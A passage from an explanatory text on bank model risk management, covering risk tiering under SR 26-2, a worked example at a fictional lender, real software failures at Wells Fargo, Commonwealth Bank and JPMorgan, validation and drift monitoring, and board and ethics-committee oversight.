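A firm cannot examine every model equally closely, so it ranks them by risk. In SR 26-2 the ranking starts with exposure, which is how much the bank's business decisions depend on the model's output. Banks can measure this by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio that the model affects. The model's purpose takes more judgement to assess, but models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier than others. Exposure and purpose together determine materiality, which the bank then considers alongside the model's inherent risk. Inherent risk rises with the model's complexity, the number and importance of its assumptions, and weaknesses in its data.

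The guidance gives no formula, so suppose Northmere writes its own. Northmere scores each model's materiality and inherent risk from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two scores. A result of 9 ranks as high, 3 to 6 as medium, and 1 or 2 as low.

The card approval model accepts 6,000 applications a day. If it understates the probability of default by one percentage point, 60 more of each day's approved customers will default than expected. Each default turns a gain of £100 into a loss of £1,900, a difference of £2,000, so the error costs £120,000 for every day's approvals. The model's purpose is to control credit losses, so its materiality is 3. Its inherent risk is also 3, because it combines hundreds of inputs and has no repayment data on the people it refused.

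Northmere buys its fraud score from a vendor. On a typical day it uses the score to block 2,000 card payments, including 500 frauds averaging £80 and 1,500 genuine payments. The model therefore prevents £40,000 of fraud a day, a third of the figure for the card model, and Northmere gives it a materiality of 2. The model's inherent risk is 3 because Northmere cannot inspect the method or data behind it.

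The marketing model selects 50,000 existing customers a month to receive a letter about a cashback offer. At 80p a letter, Northmere can waste at most £40,000 a month. The model is fairly complex, but Northmere soon learns who responded.

| | Card approval | Vendor's fraud score | Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materiality | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Inherent risk | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Result and rank | 9, high | 6, medium | 2, low |
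| Before launch | Full independent validation | Independent tests on Northmere's own payments | Short test by the marketing team |
| Monitoring | Monthly | Quarterly, and after each new version | Yearly |
| Full review | Every year | Every two years | Only if its use changes |

Northmere chose these intervals itself. SR 26-2 says only that more material models warrant more rigorous oversight, and that for an immaterial model it may be enough to identify it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that could make it material. A model can become material without any change to its code. For example, the marketing scores are used to choose letters. If the cards team began using them to decide who receives a pre-approved credit limit, the model's low rank would be wrong. Northmere can catch this by comparing the approved uses in the inventory with the systems that actually request the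 scores.

The fraud score's rank is more doubtful. The 1,500 people a day whose genuine payments fail at the till barely count in the calculation, because they cost Northmere little. If a new version doubled their number, the rank would stay the same. The Financial Stability Board defines materiality more broadly, to include a firm's ability to meet its legal obligations towards customers, and counts harm to customers as a separate risk. If Northmere scored the model's effect on customers as well as on its own accounts, and used the higher of the two scores, materiality would rise to 3 and the fraud score would rank as high risk.

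Multiplying the scores also underrates a very simple formula with a very large effect, which scores 3 × 1 = 3 and lands in the medium band. It's safer to rank every model with a materiality of 3 as high risk and give the simple ones a shorter review.

Model owners have a reason to argue for low scores, because a low rank means less work and a quicker launch. Independent risk staff should therefore have the final say. If many models sit just below the top band, or no model's rank has risen in a year, that suggests the owners have too much influence. Risk staff should also judge inherent risk before counting any safeguards, as the Financial Stability Board's draft does, and assess the remaining risk separately. Otherwise a firm can give a model a low rank because of frequent checks, then use that rank to justify ending them.

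### Wells Fargo's mortgage modification tool

None of this helps if the faulty software isn't classified as a model. SR 26-2's definition leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules, so it probably excludes both Northmere's cut-off and the step that converts wages into annual income. The exclusion is defensible, because a bank may have thousands of spreadsheets, and ordinary software testing suits a subtraction better than statistical validation does. But each bank then has to choose its own controls for such software, and two real failures suggest that this choice matters a great deal.

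After the 2008 financial crisis, the US government paid mortgage companies to lower the payments of struggling homeowners. Wells Fargo wrote its own software to decide who qualified. According to Gibbs Law Group and Paul LLP's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Approval of Proposed Class Action Settlement* (2020), filed on behalf of people who lost their homes, the programme capped the attorneys' fees that could enter the calculation, but the software added the cap to the actual fees. With fees of $1,500 and a cap of $2,000, for example, the software would have used $3,500 instead of $1,500. The inflated fees made some eligible borrowers appear ineligible.

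The bank said the error lasted from 15 March 2010 to 30 April 2018 (Fortune, 2018). It counted 870 customers whom it had wrongly refused, about 545 of whom lost their homes. A few months earlier, it had put the number of foreclosures at about 400.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, later examined the case, and Wells Fargo settled without admitting or denying its findings. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), the bank learned of the fault in late 2013, concluded that it did not affect whether borrowers could get help, and tried to correct the calculation. In March 2018 it discovered that the correction had not worked. The order listed about 3,200 mortgage accounts with wrong outcomes and about $77.2 million in compensation.

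Regulators were examining the same part of the bank during those years. *Hernandez v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A* (2022), a ruling of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts that the OCC ordered Wells Fargo in 2011 to bring its mortgage servicing into line with the programme's rules. In 2016 the OCC reported a different error, in a decision tool that had miscalculated 76,720 escrow accounts (which typically hold money for taxes and insurance) and led to about 184 wrongful refusals. The bank paid a $70 million penalty and the OCC lifted its order, almost two years before the fee error ended. The count of victims was still incomplete in October 2020, when a settlement covered 505 people who had lost their homes. Shortly afterwards the bank identified another 741.

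It is unclear whether SR 26-2 would count the tool as a model. Adding up fees is arithmetic, so the software would fall outside the definition if it then only compared the result with fixed limits. It would probably fall within the definition if it also used a statistical estimate of how borrowers would behave. The CFPB's findings do not settle this or show whether the bank had the tool on its inventory at the time. Even if the tool was listed, validators could have missed the fault if they concentrated on the statistics and did not check the fees.

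An inventory entry might have helped in late 2013 by showing a repair as outstanding until someone other than the programmer had rerun old cases and confirmed that it worked. But a bank that believed the fault was harmless might well have closed the item anyway. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2019), by Gibbs Law Group and Paul LLP, alleged a more basic failure, that Wells Fargo had never properly verified or audited the software. The settlements ended the case without a trial of that claim.

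### Commonwealth Bank's overdraft calculator

Commonwealth Bank of Australia lent to people it should have refused after it began using an automated calculator to assess personal overdraft applications in July 2011. For some applicants, the calculator set housing costs to A$0 and replaced declared living costs with a benchmark that was sometimes much lower. Suppose an applicant earned A$4,000 a month and declared A$1,800 in rent and A$2,500 in living costs, which left her A$300 short. With no rent and a benchmark of A$1,600, the calculator would have shown a monthly surplus of A$2,400.

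The error lasted until September 2015. By then the bank had approved 9,577 overdrafts that it would otherwise have declined and given another 1,152 customers too high a limit, according to *CBA pays $180,000 in penalties and will write off $2.5 million* (2016), a notice from ASIC, Australia's financial conduct regulator. The bank identified the fault in an internal review and reported it to ASIC after surveillance by the regulator.

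A bank executive, Clive van Horen, later told a public inquiry that the bank had several controls that would normally catch such errors, the Australian Associated Press reported. None caught this one for more than four years, though the repair took 17 days once the bank found the problem. One reason the controls missed it may be that it affected a small share of customers. Commonwealth Bank (2016) put them at fewer than 2% of those with personal overdrafts, too few for extra defaults to stand out in an overall figure.

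This calculator would probably not count as a model under SR 26-2, which does not apply in Australia but is a useful test. The benchmark may have come from statistics, but the calculator only had to look it up and subtract it. Listing and testing the calculator would have been more likely to help here than at Wells Fargo, because anyone who worked through an affected application by hand before launch would have seen the calculator take in a rent figure and return zero.

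### Listing decisions as well as models

Both tools would also have ranked low on financial exposure alone. Wells Fargo's $77.2 million in compensation was about 0.004% of its $1.78 trillion in assets, and Commonwealth Bank wrote off about A$2.5 million. A wider definition of "model" would therefore not have been enough if the banks still ranked models only by their own financial exposure.

A sensible rule is to list any software whose output can lead to a customer being refused, charged or blocked, whether or not it is a model, and to record separately which entries meet the supervisor's definition of a model. Even a long list should not overstretch the experts, because the rule leaves out most spreadsheets and the simple tools it adds need neither a statistician nor a long report. Each of these tools needs an owner and a few worked examples with known answers, which are rerun whenever the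 software or its data change.

At Northmere, the rule would add the cut-off and the wage conversion to the inventory. Testing the conversion once at launch would not have been enough, because the supplier changed its labels later. If an employee on weekly pay had agreed to let Northmere fetch her account through the live feed every morning, the error would have shown up in her income on the first day.

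## Validating, approving and monitoring a model

A worked example can expose an error in converting weekly pay to annual pay because the correct answer is known, but no one knows an applicant's true probability of default. If Northmere's model gives an applicant a 4.6% chance of defaulting and she defaults, the estimate may still have been right. Only the outcomes of many similar customers can show whether the estimates are accurate, and those outcomes take a year to arrive. A lender therefore has to check the reasoning and data behind a model before launch, then check its results for as long as it stays in use.

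The Financial Stability Board notes that AI systems have no standard set of life-cycle stages. A workable sequence for most models is statement of purpose, development, validation, approval, use, change and retirement.

### From purpose to approval

Under the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, sound model development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose. Northmere's might be "to estimate the probability that a new card customer will default within a year, for use in accepting or refusing applications". The statement also has to define default. A model that predicts payments 30 days late will pick out many forgetful people, while one that predicts payments 90 days late will mostly pick out people who cannot pay.

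Developers then build the model on data from some past customers and test it on others. In an out-of-sample test, they hold back some customers from the same period, say a fifth of those who joined in 2022 and 2023. In an out-of-time test, they use customers who joined later, say in 2024. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, because the held-back customers lived through the same economy as those used to build it. Developers can also overestimate a model by trying 50 versions on the same test data and keeping the best, since some of its advantage will be luck. They should record how many versions they tried and keep one set of data unused until the final test.

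SR 26-2 divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine the design, the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests. Theory may be of little help with a machine-learning model that combines hundreds of inputs. The guidance suggests that measuring how the model uses its inputs, or comparing it with other models, is more practical. At Northmere, a validator could raise the income in an application and see whether the estimated risk falls. She could also read the files of the applicants whom the new model and the old scorecard rate most differently.

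She should also test the whole path from application form to decision, including the kind of ordinary arithmetic that failed at Wells Fargo and Commonwealth Bank.

Approval can come with conditions. Northmere's chief risk officer might approve the card model for new cards only, cap it at 1,000 decisions a day for the first month, and require that the income data be fixed by 30 June. The riskiest models may also go to a committee. SR 26-2 allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete, for example when the business need is urgent. The bank should then tell those affected about the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. This exception makes sense when criminals have found a way around the old fraud model and every week of delay costs customers money. But a manager with a sales target could claim urgency for almost any model, so the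 permission should expire on a fixed date unless someone outside the business renews it.

### Who can stop the model

SR 26-2 leaves the allocation of powers to each bank. Northmere's might look like this.

| Step | Who can stop the model | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Head of cards; compliance staff | The use is unlawful, or a simpler tool would do |
| Development | Lead developer | The model fails on later customers |
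| Validation | Validator | She cannot reproduce the results, or finds a serious flaw |
| Approval | Chief risk officer | The remaining risk is too high |
| Use | Head of cards; risk staff who monitor the model | Results leave the agreed range, or a condition has expired |
| Change | Validator | Nobody can explain why the new version gives different results |
| Retirement | Owner of any system that still uses the scores | The replacement is not ready |

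The table omits internal auditors because they check the process and do not repeat the validation. If they find that the head of cards launched a model over a validator's objection, they report it to the board.

These powers are of little use unless people can use them without damaging their careers. For effective challenge, Northmere needs at least one validator who could have built the model herself, or the money to hire one. The head of cards should not set her bonus or her deadline, because that would threaten her independence. Giving her the standing to force changes is harder, but it helps if a model stays blocked during a dispute, so that delay hurts the business rather than the validator, and if the chief risk officer has to give written reasons for overruling her.

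SR 26-2 places less weight on organisational structure because the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review. This is reasonable up to a point, since a developer from another team may find more faults than a separate validation department that lacks the skill. But an auditor can check reporting lines more easily than a lender's claim that its reviews are rigorous. An auditor can also examine what the validators' objections led to. If the validators have reviewed 40 models in two years without delaying a launch or changing a design, either the developers are exceptionally good or the challenge isn't effective.

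### Comparing predicted and actual defaults

Once a group of customers has held cards for a year, Northmere can compare the defaults the model predicted with those that occurred. Suppose it takes 100,000 customers, about 16 days' approvals, and divides them into bands by the score they received when they applied. Each band's predicted defaults are the sum of its customers' probabilities of default. Underwriters approved everyone in the 4–5% band, and the software approved the rest.

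| Score when they applied | Customers | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 40,000 | 240 | 160 | 0.4% |
| 1–2% | 30,000 | 450 | 340 | 1.1% |
| 2–3% | 15,000 | 375 | 360 | 2.4% |
| 3–4% | 10,000 | 350 | 550 | 5.5% |
| 4–5% | 5,000 | 225 | 235 | 4.7% |
| All | 100,000 | 1,640 | 1,645 | 1.6% |

The model is too pessimistic about the safest customers and far too optimistic about those who scored between 3% and 4%, but its total is almost exactly right, so a manager who saw only the last row would miss both errors. In the 3% to 4% band, 5.5% of customers defaulted, above the 5% at which Northmere breaks even. Northmere expected to earn £300,000 from those 10,000 customers but lost £100,000, because each of the 200 extra defaults left it £2,000 worse off.

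Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 200 defaults. If customers defaulted independently, the number of defaults in that band would typically vary by about 18 in either direction. Defaults tend to cluster, for instance when a large employer closes, so the true variation is wider. Validators should look for such an event before they blame the model.

Customers in the 4–5% band did better than those in the band below, although the model rated them as riskier. Perhaps the underwriters rejected the worst of the referrals, but Northmere cannot confirm this from the table because it does not know how those applicants would have behaved.

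The comparison also leaves out everyone the software refused, so its results could look excellent in every band while Northmere kept turning away creditworthy people whose weekly pay the software had misread.

Northmere could learn something about the applicants it refuses by approving a few at random. Suppose it gives cards to 1,000 people who score between 6% and 8%, after checking that each can afford the repayments. If the model is right and 7% default, Northmere earns £93,000 from the 930 who repay and loses £133,000 on the 70 who do not, a net loss of £40,000. If only 3% default, it makes £40,000 and learns that it has been turning away good customers. It would still learn nothing about people who score above 8%. Some of those who default will also end up worse off than if Northmere had refused them, so low credit limits are essential. A cheaper method is to ask a credit bureau how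 refused applicants managed loans from other lenders, but people who found credit elsewhere may differ from those who did not.

### Detecting a change in the applicants

A year is a long time to wait for a warning. Lenders therefore also compare the scores of current applicants with those of the people on whom they developed the model. A common measure is the population stability index, which adds up the following quantity over all score bands:

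(actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

The expected share is the proportion of applicants who fell into the band during development, the actual share is the proportion now, and ln is the natural logarithm. If nothing has changed, the index is zero. Both factors are positive when a band's share grows and negative when it shrinks, so every change adds to the total. As a rule of thumb, lenders treat an index below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a reason to investigate.

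The fault in Northmere's wage data, which affected 500 applicants a day, shows how much depends on whose scores go into the calculation.

| Score band | Expected share | All applicants | Adds to index | Weekly-paid applicants | Adds to index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 44% | 43.00% | 0.0002 | 24% | 0.12 |
| 2–4% | 16% | 15.65% | 0.0001 | 9% | 0.04 |
| 4–6% | 8% | 7.85% | 0.0000 | 5% | 0.01 |
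| Above 6% | 32% | 33.50% | 0.0007 | 62% | 0.20 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.001 | 100% | 0.37 |

The index is 0.001 for all applicants together, which is too low to cause concern. For applicants paid weekly it is 0.37, and Northmere could have calculated that on the evening of the first day. The index can therefore reveal an error about refused applicants that a comparison of defaults never will, but only if someone calculates it for the right group.

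Splitting applicants into small groups creates false alarms. With four bands and no real change, chance alone produces an average index of about 3 divided by the number of applicants in the group, which is 0.006 for 500 applicants and 0.15 for 20. Small groups therefore need a longer monitoring period, such as a month of applications.

The index can also rise harmlessly, for example when an advertising campaign attracts wealthier applicants and the model scores them all correctly. And it can stay at zero while the model fails. If rising rents make tenants more likely to default but the model gives them the same scores as before, the share of applicants in each band does not change. To detect the problem, Northmere would have to wait for the defaults or watch for early signs such as missed first payments.

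### Changing and retiring a model

If Northmere rebuilds the model because of the losses in the 3–4% band, the new version should go through the same steps as the old one. In addition, both versions should score every applicant for a few months, while only the old one affects decisions. Staff should then examine the applicants for whom the two versions would lead to different decisions.

They also need to reconsider any limit that depends on the scores. If the new version halves everyone's score and managers leave the cut-off at 5%, Northmere will accept people who scored up to 10% under the old version. If the old version was right about someone it scored at 8%, Northmere loses £60 on average by lending to her. Every document could state that the cut-off had not changed, although the lender was taking far more risk.

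Extending a model to a new purpose needs similar care. SR 26-2 recommends considering further analysis and a review of existing controls. If Northmere applied its card model to car loans, for example, the debts would be larger and the terms longer, and Northmere could repossess the car.

When a model is retired, its owner checks that no other system still requests its scores. Northmere should keep a working copy of the model to explain old decisions, and perhaps to fall back on if the replacement fails.

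### Testing a vendor's model without its code

Northmere's fraud score comes from a vendor that withholds its code and data. SR 26-2 still expects a bank, or an outside party it hires, to validate such a product and monitor its results. A bank that has had the product adapted to its needs should document and justify the changes.

Northmere can do much of this without the code. It can send the vendor a month of old card payments without saying which were fraudulent, then compare the scores with the known outcomes. Suppose the month contains 18,750 frauds and the score catches 15,000 of them, or 80%. If the vendor's brochure promised 95%, Northmere can raise the shortfall at the next renewal. The payments must be more recent than the vendor's development data, because vendors often pool data from their clients and the model may otherwise be tested on payments it was trained on.

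Validators can also change one detail of a payment at a time. For example, they might submit the same £60 payment at noon and at midnight, or at a supermarket and at a jeweller, and ask the vendor to explain any surprising jump in the model's output. They can also compare the product with a simple model of their own. If a ten-line rule catches 78% of the fraud and blocks fewer genuine payments, the vendor's product may not be worth its price.

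To detect unannounced updates, Northmere can send the vendor the same 1,000 invented payments every morning. If the scores move, something has changed at the vendor. This works only if the vendor offers a test mode that ignores recent activity, because many fraud scores depend on how a card was used in the past hour.

These tests cover only the cases someone thought to try, and they cannot show why the model gives a particular score. They also give Northmere no power over the vendor, so it needs contract terms that provide for notice of changes, access to the previous version and help with investigations. It also needs a substitute for the model, such as simple fraud rules that it can switch on within an hour. Without one, a risk officer who finds a serious fault would have to choose between a bad model and no fraud control, and would probably keep the model.

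### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The press called the trader behind them the London Whale because his positions were so large. He worked for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) draws on nearly 90,000 documents and quotes extensively from the bank's own task force report. Together the two reports give an unusually detailed account of a model that passed its review.

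The model estimated value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about five trading days in 100. The bank capped each unit's VaR, so the model's estimates limited how much the traders could buy, much as a cut-off limits whom a lender accepts. The model made no decisions about customers.

In January 2012 the investment office broke its limit of $95 million. Senior managers temporarily raised the limit to $105 million, and the office broke that too. A new VaR model was almost ready. Its developer, Patrick Hagan, worked with the traders and had never designed one before. The manager who oversaw the trading had asked him to build it, and Hagan told Senate investigators that he felt rushed.

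The traders had an argument for a new model. According to Hagan, losses had not exceeded the old model's estimate on any day in the previous year. By the bank's own definition, they should have exceeded it on 12 or 13 days, and if each day were independent, the chance of none would be less than one in 100,000. The old model therefore probably overstated the risk in that year's markets, but that record was a poor guide to a portfolio that was about to triple in size. The office had another reason to want lower figures, because a December 2011 plan proposed to cut its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold, by $13 billion, and more than half of the cut was to come from changing models.

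The bank's Model Review Group found problems with the new model, including that staff calculated VaR by hand in spreadsheets, which it called "error prone". It asked for action plans, including one to automate the work. The approval set no deadlines for these plans, and nobody completed them. The reviewers did little testing against past results, because the investment office lacked the data, and they never compared the new model's output with the old one's. In an email, staff agreed to start using the model before the review finished if the January tests looked all right.

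The bank approved the model on 30 January but applied it from 27 January. The investment office's VaR for that day fell from $132 million to $66 million, and nobody with the power to stop the model asked why it had fallen. A former head of market risk at the bank said in Treasury & Risk's *Iksil Took Big Risks for Years* (2012) that new models usually ran beside old ones for about three months. Another former risk manager thought a change large enough to halve VaR would probably have needed the chief risk officer's approval, but the approval email came from a member of the model risk group.

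The spreadsheets contained mistakes that lowered VaR further. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that the bank's investigation blamed part of the loss on an error in a formula. Forensic Legibility, an anonymous website, describes the error as dividing by the sum of two numbers instead of by their average. If a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, for example, the change is 9.5% of the average (2.1%) but only 4.8% of the sum (4.2%). The sum is always twice the average, so the formula would halve every movement it measured. This matches the bank's finding, quoted by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, that the error probably muted volatility by a factor of two.

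Neither investigation established how much of the fall in VaR came from that formula and how much came from other causes. Hagan said that the new method generally gave results about 20% lower than the old one, though he never fully understood the old model and could not say exactly why. The model also included a component that the reviewers had neither tested nor approved.

Managers had discussed lowering the office's limit from $95 million to $70 million to match the new model, but left it unchanged, which gave the traders room to buy. Their positions grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March, measured by the amount of debt the contracts covered. On 6 April, VaR was $68 million under the new model and would have been $192 million under the old one, about twice the limit.

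The bank did have a warning from another of its models, which estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets. By late February the estimate was $6.3 billion. The investment office's chief market risk officer wrote to the trading manager that the numbers looked "like garbage". The final loss was close to the estimate, though partly by coincidence, since the model estimated losses in an extreme case, not a likely one. The Senate staff concluded that the office could still have avoided its large, costly trades of late March if it had heeded the figure. Risk staff doubted this high estimate of risk but accepted the other model's low one, when a cautious reviewer should do the opposite.

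The bank dropped the new VaR model in May 2012. Its main supervisor, the OCC, had received copies of internal emails about the change but did not ask about it at the time. In November the OCC concluded that the bank had been using several VaR models without proper review, and called the bank's management of them an unsafe and unsound practice. Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick (2014), in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z*, put the bank's total penalties from the affair at $1.02 billion. Those penalties also covered other failings, such as how the bank valued the trades.

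Approval failed here mainly because the reviewers' warnings had no consequences. They had identified the manual spreadsheets as a danger, and a more talented team might have written much the same report. A deadline would have helped more, such as a rule that the old model would return automatically on 1 March if nobody had automated the calculation. A requirement to explain any new version that sharply lowers measured risk would also have helped. The Senate staff recommended that supervisors investigate such models.

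### Real defects and paperwork

Bankers often complain that validation produces long documents that nobody reads, and JPMorgan's case partly supports them. The bank approved the VaR model almost ten months after SR 11-7 was issued. It had a review group, a written review and a list of actions, but still let the traders use the model.

Supervisors' investigations suggest that many defects remain to be found. The European Central Bank completed its Targeted Review of Internal Models in 2021, after about 200 investigations at 65 banks. The review covered models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements, and produced more than 5,000 findings that the banks had to address. It raised their risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion. With a capital requirement of 10% of those assets, the banks would need about €27.5 billion more capital to absorb losses.

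The number of findings alone is weak evidence, because a missing document can count as a finding. The change in risk-weighted assets is stronger evidence, although some of it reflects a stricter and more uniform reading of the rules. Supervisors had already approved these models for calculating capital, and the banks' own staff were supposed to validate them regularly, so either the validators had missed the defects or they had reported them and nobody had acted. The corrections also raised measured risk overall, as one would expect if banks scrutinise a model less when it saves them capital.

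The UK's evidence is less direct. Under SS1/23, the PRA asked banks to assess their own model risk management against its principles and to draw up plans to fix any shortfalls. A self-assessment can show that a bank lacks a complete model inventory or has too few validators, but not how many faults the validators miss, because the people who missed them supply the answers.

A lender can test for itself whether its validators find faults. Northmere could hide a known fault, such as the old wage error, in a copy of the card model and give the copy to validators who do not know about the fault. The complaint about paperwork is justified at Northmere if they return an 80-page report that misses the fault, but the report's length matters much less if they find it in two days.

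Cost alone is a weak reason to validate an important model less. Losses in Northmere's 3–4% band left it about £25,000 worse off than predicted for each day's approvals, so a £100,000 validation that found the problem would pay for itself after four days' approvals. But a manager who cuts validation to save money will probably start with the tests for faults that harm only refused applicants. Those tests should therefore be a condition of approval, and the model should stop running if nobody has done them by a set date.

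## Setting up board oversight and an ethics committee

A rule against launching untested models is useful only if the head of the card business cannot persuade someone to waive it. The chief risk officer can refuse, but she works for a chief executive who may want the launch just as much. The board hires and fires the chief executive, so it is the body inside the firm best placed to back the risk officer's refusal. But directors are part-time, and few can follow a validation report. Each firm has to choose which decisions its directors keep, who makes the others, and what the directors see afterwards.

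### What the directors decide themselves

Under the Financial Stability Board's draft practices, directors and senior managers set the firm's risk appetite (the amount and types of risk it will accept) and any prohibited uses of AI, and provide the money and skills to make these limits work. How they share these tasks varies, because in some countries the board only supervises managers and has no executive role.

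A risk appetite statement has to be specific enough that people can tell when someone has breached it. Northmere's first version read "We have a low appetite for unfair outcomes", and nobody could have proved that a manager had ignored it. Under the stricter second version, software may refuse new applicants by itself but may not close an existing customer's account, and no model may infer health or religion from payments. If the refusal rate for any group of at least 1,000 applicants rises by more than five percentage points in a month, the cards team must explain the rise within a week.

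Limits cost money. Suppose the directors also want a person to confirm every refusal of an existing customer, and 400 of the 3,200 people the software declines each day are existing customers. At 15 minutes each, these reviews take 100 hours a day, the work of about 13 more underwriters. If the directors adopt the limit without paying for the staff, the current underwriters will confirm the extra refusals without reviewing them properly.

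Boards should also review past decisions not to use AI, according to the draft. If Northmere's directors had rejected bank-transaction data five years ago, the lender might still be turning away people with healthy finances but short credit histories.

Directors need some training for this work. The draft describes large international groups whose directors and senior managers took master classes, developed with universities and consultants, to build a "transformative mindset". Such courses probably help a board adopt an AI strategy, but a director who has to question that strategy might learn more from spending an afternoon studying two or three of the firm's own failures, such as the wage error.

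### Five places for the detailed work

| Body | Members | Task | Power | When a matter reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | All directors | Sets risk appetite, prohibited uses and resources | Final decision | Yearly, and after a serious failure |
| Board's risk committee | Directors, mostly independent of management | Checks that managers stay within the limits | Can call managers to account; recommends changes to the board | Quarterly, and after any breach |
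| Dedicated board committee | Directors, some with technical knowledge | Oversees automated decisions and their ethics | Whatever the board delegates | Quarterly, and before a new kind of use |
| Executive committee | Senior managers from risk, compliance, technology and the business | Reviews individual uses | Can refuse, if its charter allows | Before launch and before major changes |
| Outside advisory panel | Academics, consumer advocates, customers | Comments on hard cases | Usually advice only | When the firm asks, or when its charter requires |

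Nobody in the firm can overrule the full board, but it has very little time for models. A board that meets eight times a year for four hours each time, and gives models 5% of its agenda, spends about an hour and a half a year on them.

The risk committee already knows how to work with limits and reports, and it sees the credit losses that a bad model causes. It is less likely to notice applicants a model wrongly rejects, because they never appear in the accounts. It also depends on managers to bring it the right information. JPMorgan's board had a risk committee in 2012, while the London Whale's positions were growing. A review by the bank's directors later concluded that managers had not brought the problems to that committee in time.

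A dedicated board committee has more time and can recruit directors who understand the technology, but other directors may stop paying attention. It can also become unclear which committee is responsible for what. For example, if one looks at a credit model's losses and another at its fairness, each may assume the other has asked about the data. A dedicated committee best suits a firm whose business consists mostly of automated decisions, such as an online lender.

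Executives on an ethics committee know the products and can meet every week if necessary. But their bonuses often depend on launches, and they may have to refuse a colleague whose support they will soon need. Firms sometimes call a committee of executives an "ethics board", which suggests that directors sit on it, and the membership list shows whether any do.

People from outside the firm have no bonus at stake and may think of customers the executives have never met. But they see only what the firm shows them, and the firm can usually ignore their advice without giving a reason.

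### A charter for Northmere

Northmere combines three of these designs. The full board sets the limits, its risk committee checks them, and an executive ethics committee with two outside members reviews individual uses.

The chief risk officer chairs the ethics committee. The other inside members are the head of compliance, the head of complaints and the senior validator. The head of complaints is included because she is often the first to hear from people a model has treated wrongly. The outside members are a debt adviser and a statistician, and the committee cannot meet without at least one of them. The head of cards presents proposals but has no vote.

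A proposal goes to the committee if it would let software refuse, charge or block customers in a new way, use a new kind of personal data, or remove a human step. Risk staff have the final say on whether a proposal meets any of these tests, as they do on the ranking of models. Disputes between a validator and a model's owner also go to the committee, and any employee can refer a use that worries them.

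The tests for which proposals go to the committee have to be narrow enough to leave it time to review each one properly. If 30 proposals a year qualify, twelve two-hour meetings allow 48 minutes for each. If every change to every model qualified and the committee received 300, it would have less than five minutes for each and would approve nearly everything.

Northmere's ethics committee can approve a proposal, refuse it, or approve it with conditions that expire on a fixed date. The chief executive can overrule a refusal only in writing, and the board's risk committee must receive the reasons before the launch. An absolute veto would be simpler, but it would let the ethics committee refuse too often while its members bore few of the consequences, such as the fraud that continues while they delay a better fraud model. It would also blur responsibility, because a manager who answers personally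 for a model could blame the committee for the decision.

### One page a quarter

The draft practices list the information directors receive about AI, including business plans, risk and performance reports, failures and the firm's response to them, and audit findings. Some firms add measures of adoption, such as time saved and staff use. This material could easily fill 200 pages, so Northmere puts a single page at the front.

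In this example, the supplier of bank data changed its wage labels 30 days before the end of the quarter, and nobody at Northmere has noticed.

| Quarterly report to the board's risk committee | Last quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Card applications | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Refused by software, all applicants | 32.0% | 32.5% |
| Refused by software, group with the largest rise (45,000 applicants with weekly pay) | 32.0% | 42.0% |
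| Referrals in which the underwriter overrode the software | 6% | 2% |
| Refused applicants who asked for a review | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Refusals reversed after a review | 100 | 420 |
| Actual defaults against prediction, all customers | 1% below | 0.3% above |
| Actual defaults against prediction, worst score band | 12% above | 57% above |
| High-risk models past their validation deadline | 0 | 2 |
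| Ethics committee: approved / approved with conditions / refused | 3 / 4 / 1 | 4 / 4 / 0 |
| Ethics committee conditions past their deadline | 1 | 4 |
| Refusals that the chief executive overruled | 0 | 1 |

A director with no training in statistics can ask why refusals of people with weekly pay rose by ten percentage points while the overall rate barely moved. Chance cannot explain the rise, since it would typically move the rate in a group of 45,000 by only about 0.2 points. The reversals point to the same fault, because reviewers overturned 10% of the refusals they examined last quarter and 35% this quarter. The director can ask what the 420 applicants whose refusals were overturned had in common. An underwriter who had compared a few of their payslips with the stored incomes could answer within a day.

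Overrides may have fallen because the model improved or because the underwriters stopped looking closely. The director cannot tell which from the page, but she can ask the auditors to read 50 of the files.

Other figures look reassuring but do not help a board oversee decisions. Northmere could report that its model was "98.4% accurate", but only 1.6% of its customers default, so software that predicted no defaults at all would be just as accurate. Knowing what share of staff have completed AI training does not help directors ask useful questions about any decision.

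Whoever prepares the page can hide a problem by choosing which groups to show. Internal audit should fix the list of groups in advance, and the page should always include the group with the largest rise. A quarterly report is also far too slow to act as an alarm, because the wage fault causes 150 wrongful refusals a day. Under Northmere's five-point limit, the chief risk officer should learn of the fault much sooner. The quarterly page lets directors check whether that happened and, if not, why.

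### Arrangements at four banks

Commonwealth Bank, whose overdraft calculator ignored some applicants' rent, now publishes the most detailed account of its AI oversight. According to its *Our approach to adopting AI* (2025), the bank treats AI as a material risk, so the board sets its appetite for that risk every year. The board has its own Risk & Compliance Committee. A separate AI Risk Committee consists of managers, and iTnews' *CBA sets up dedicated AI risk committee for governance* places it below executive level. This committee oversees the bank's rules on AI risk, but its role in individual cases is advisory, and it gives "challenge and advice" on riskier uses. Another management body, the Model Risk Governance Committee, supports the approval of models, and an authorised individual must approve each one before deployment.

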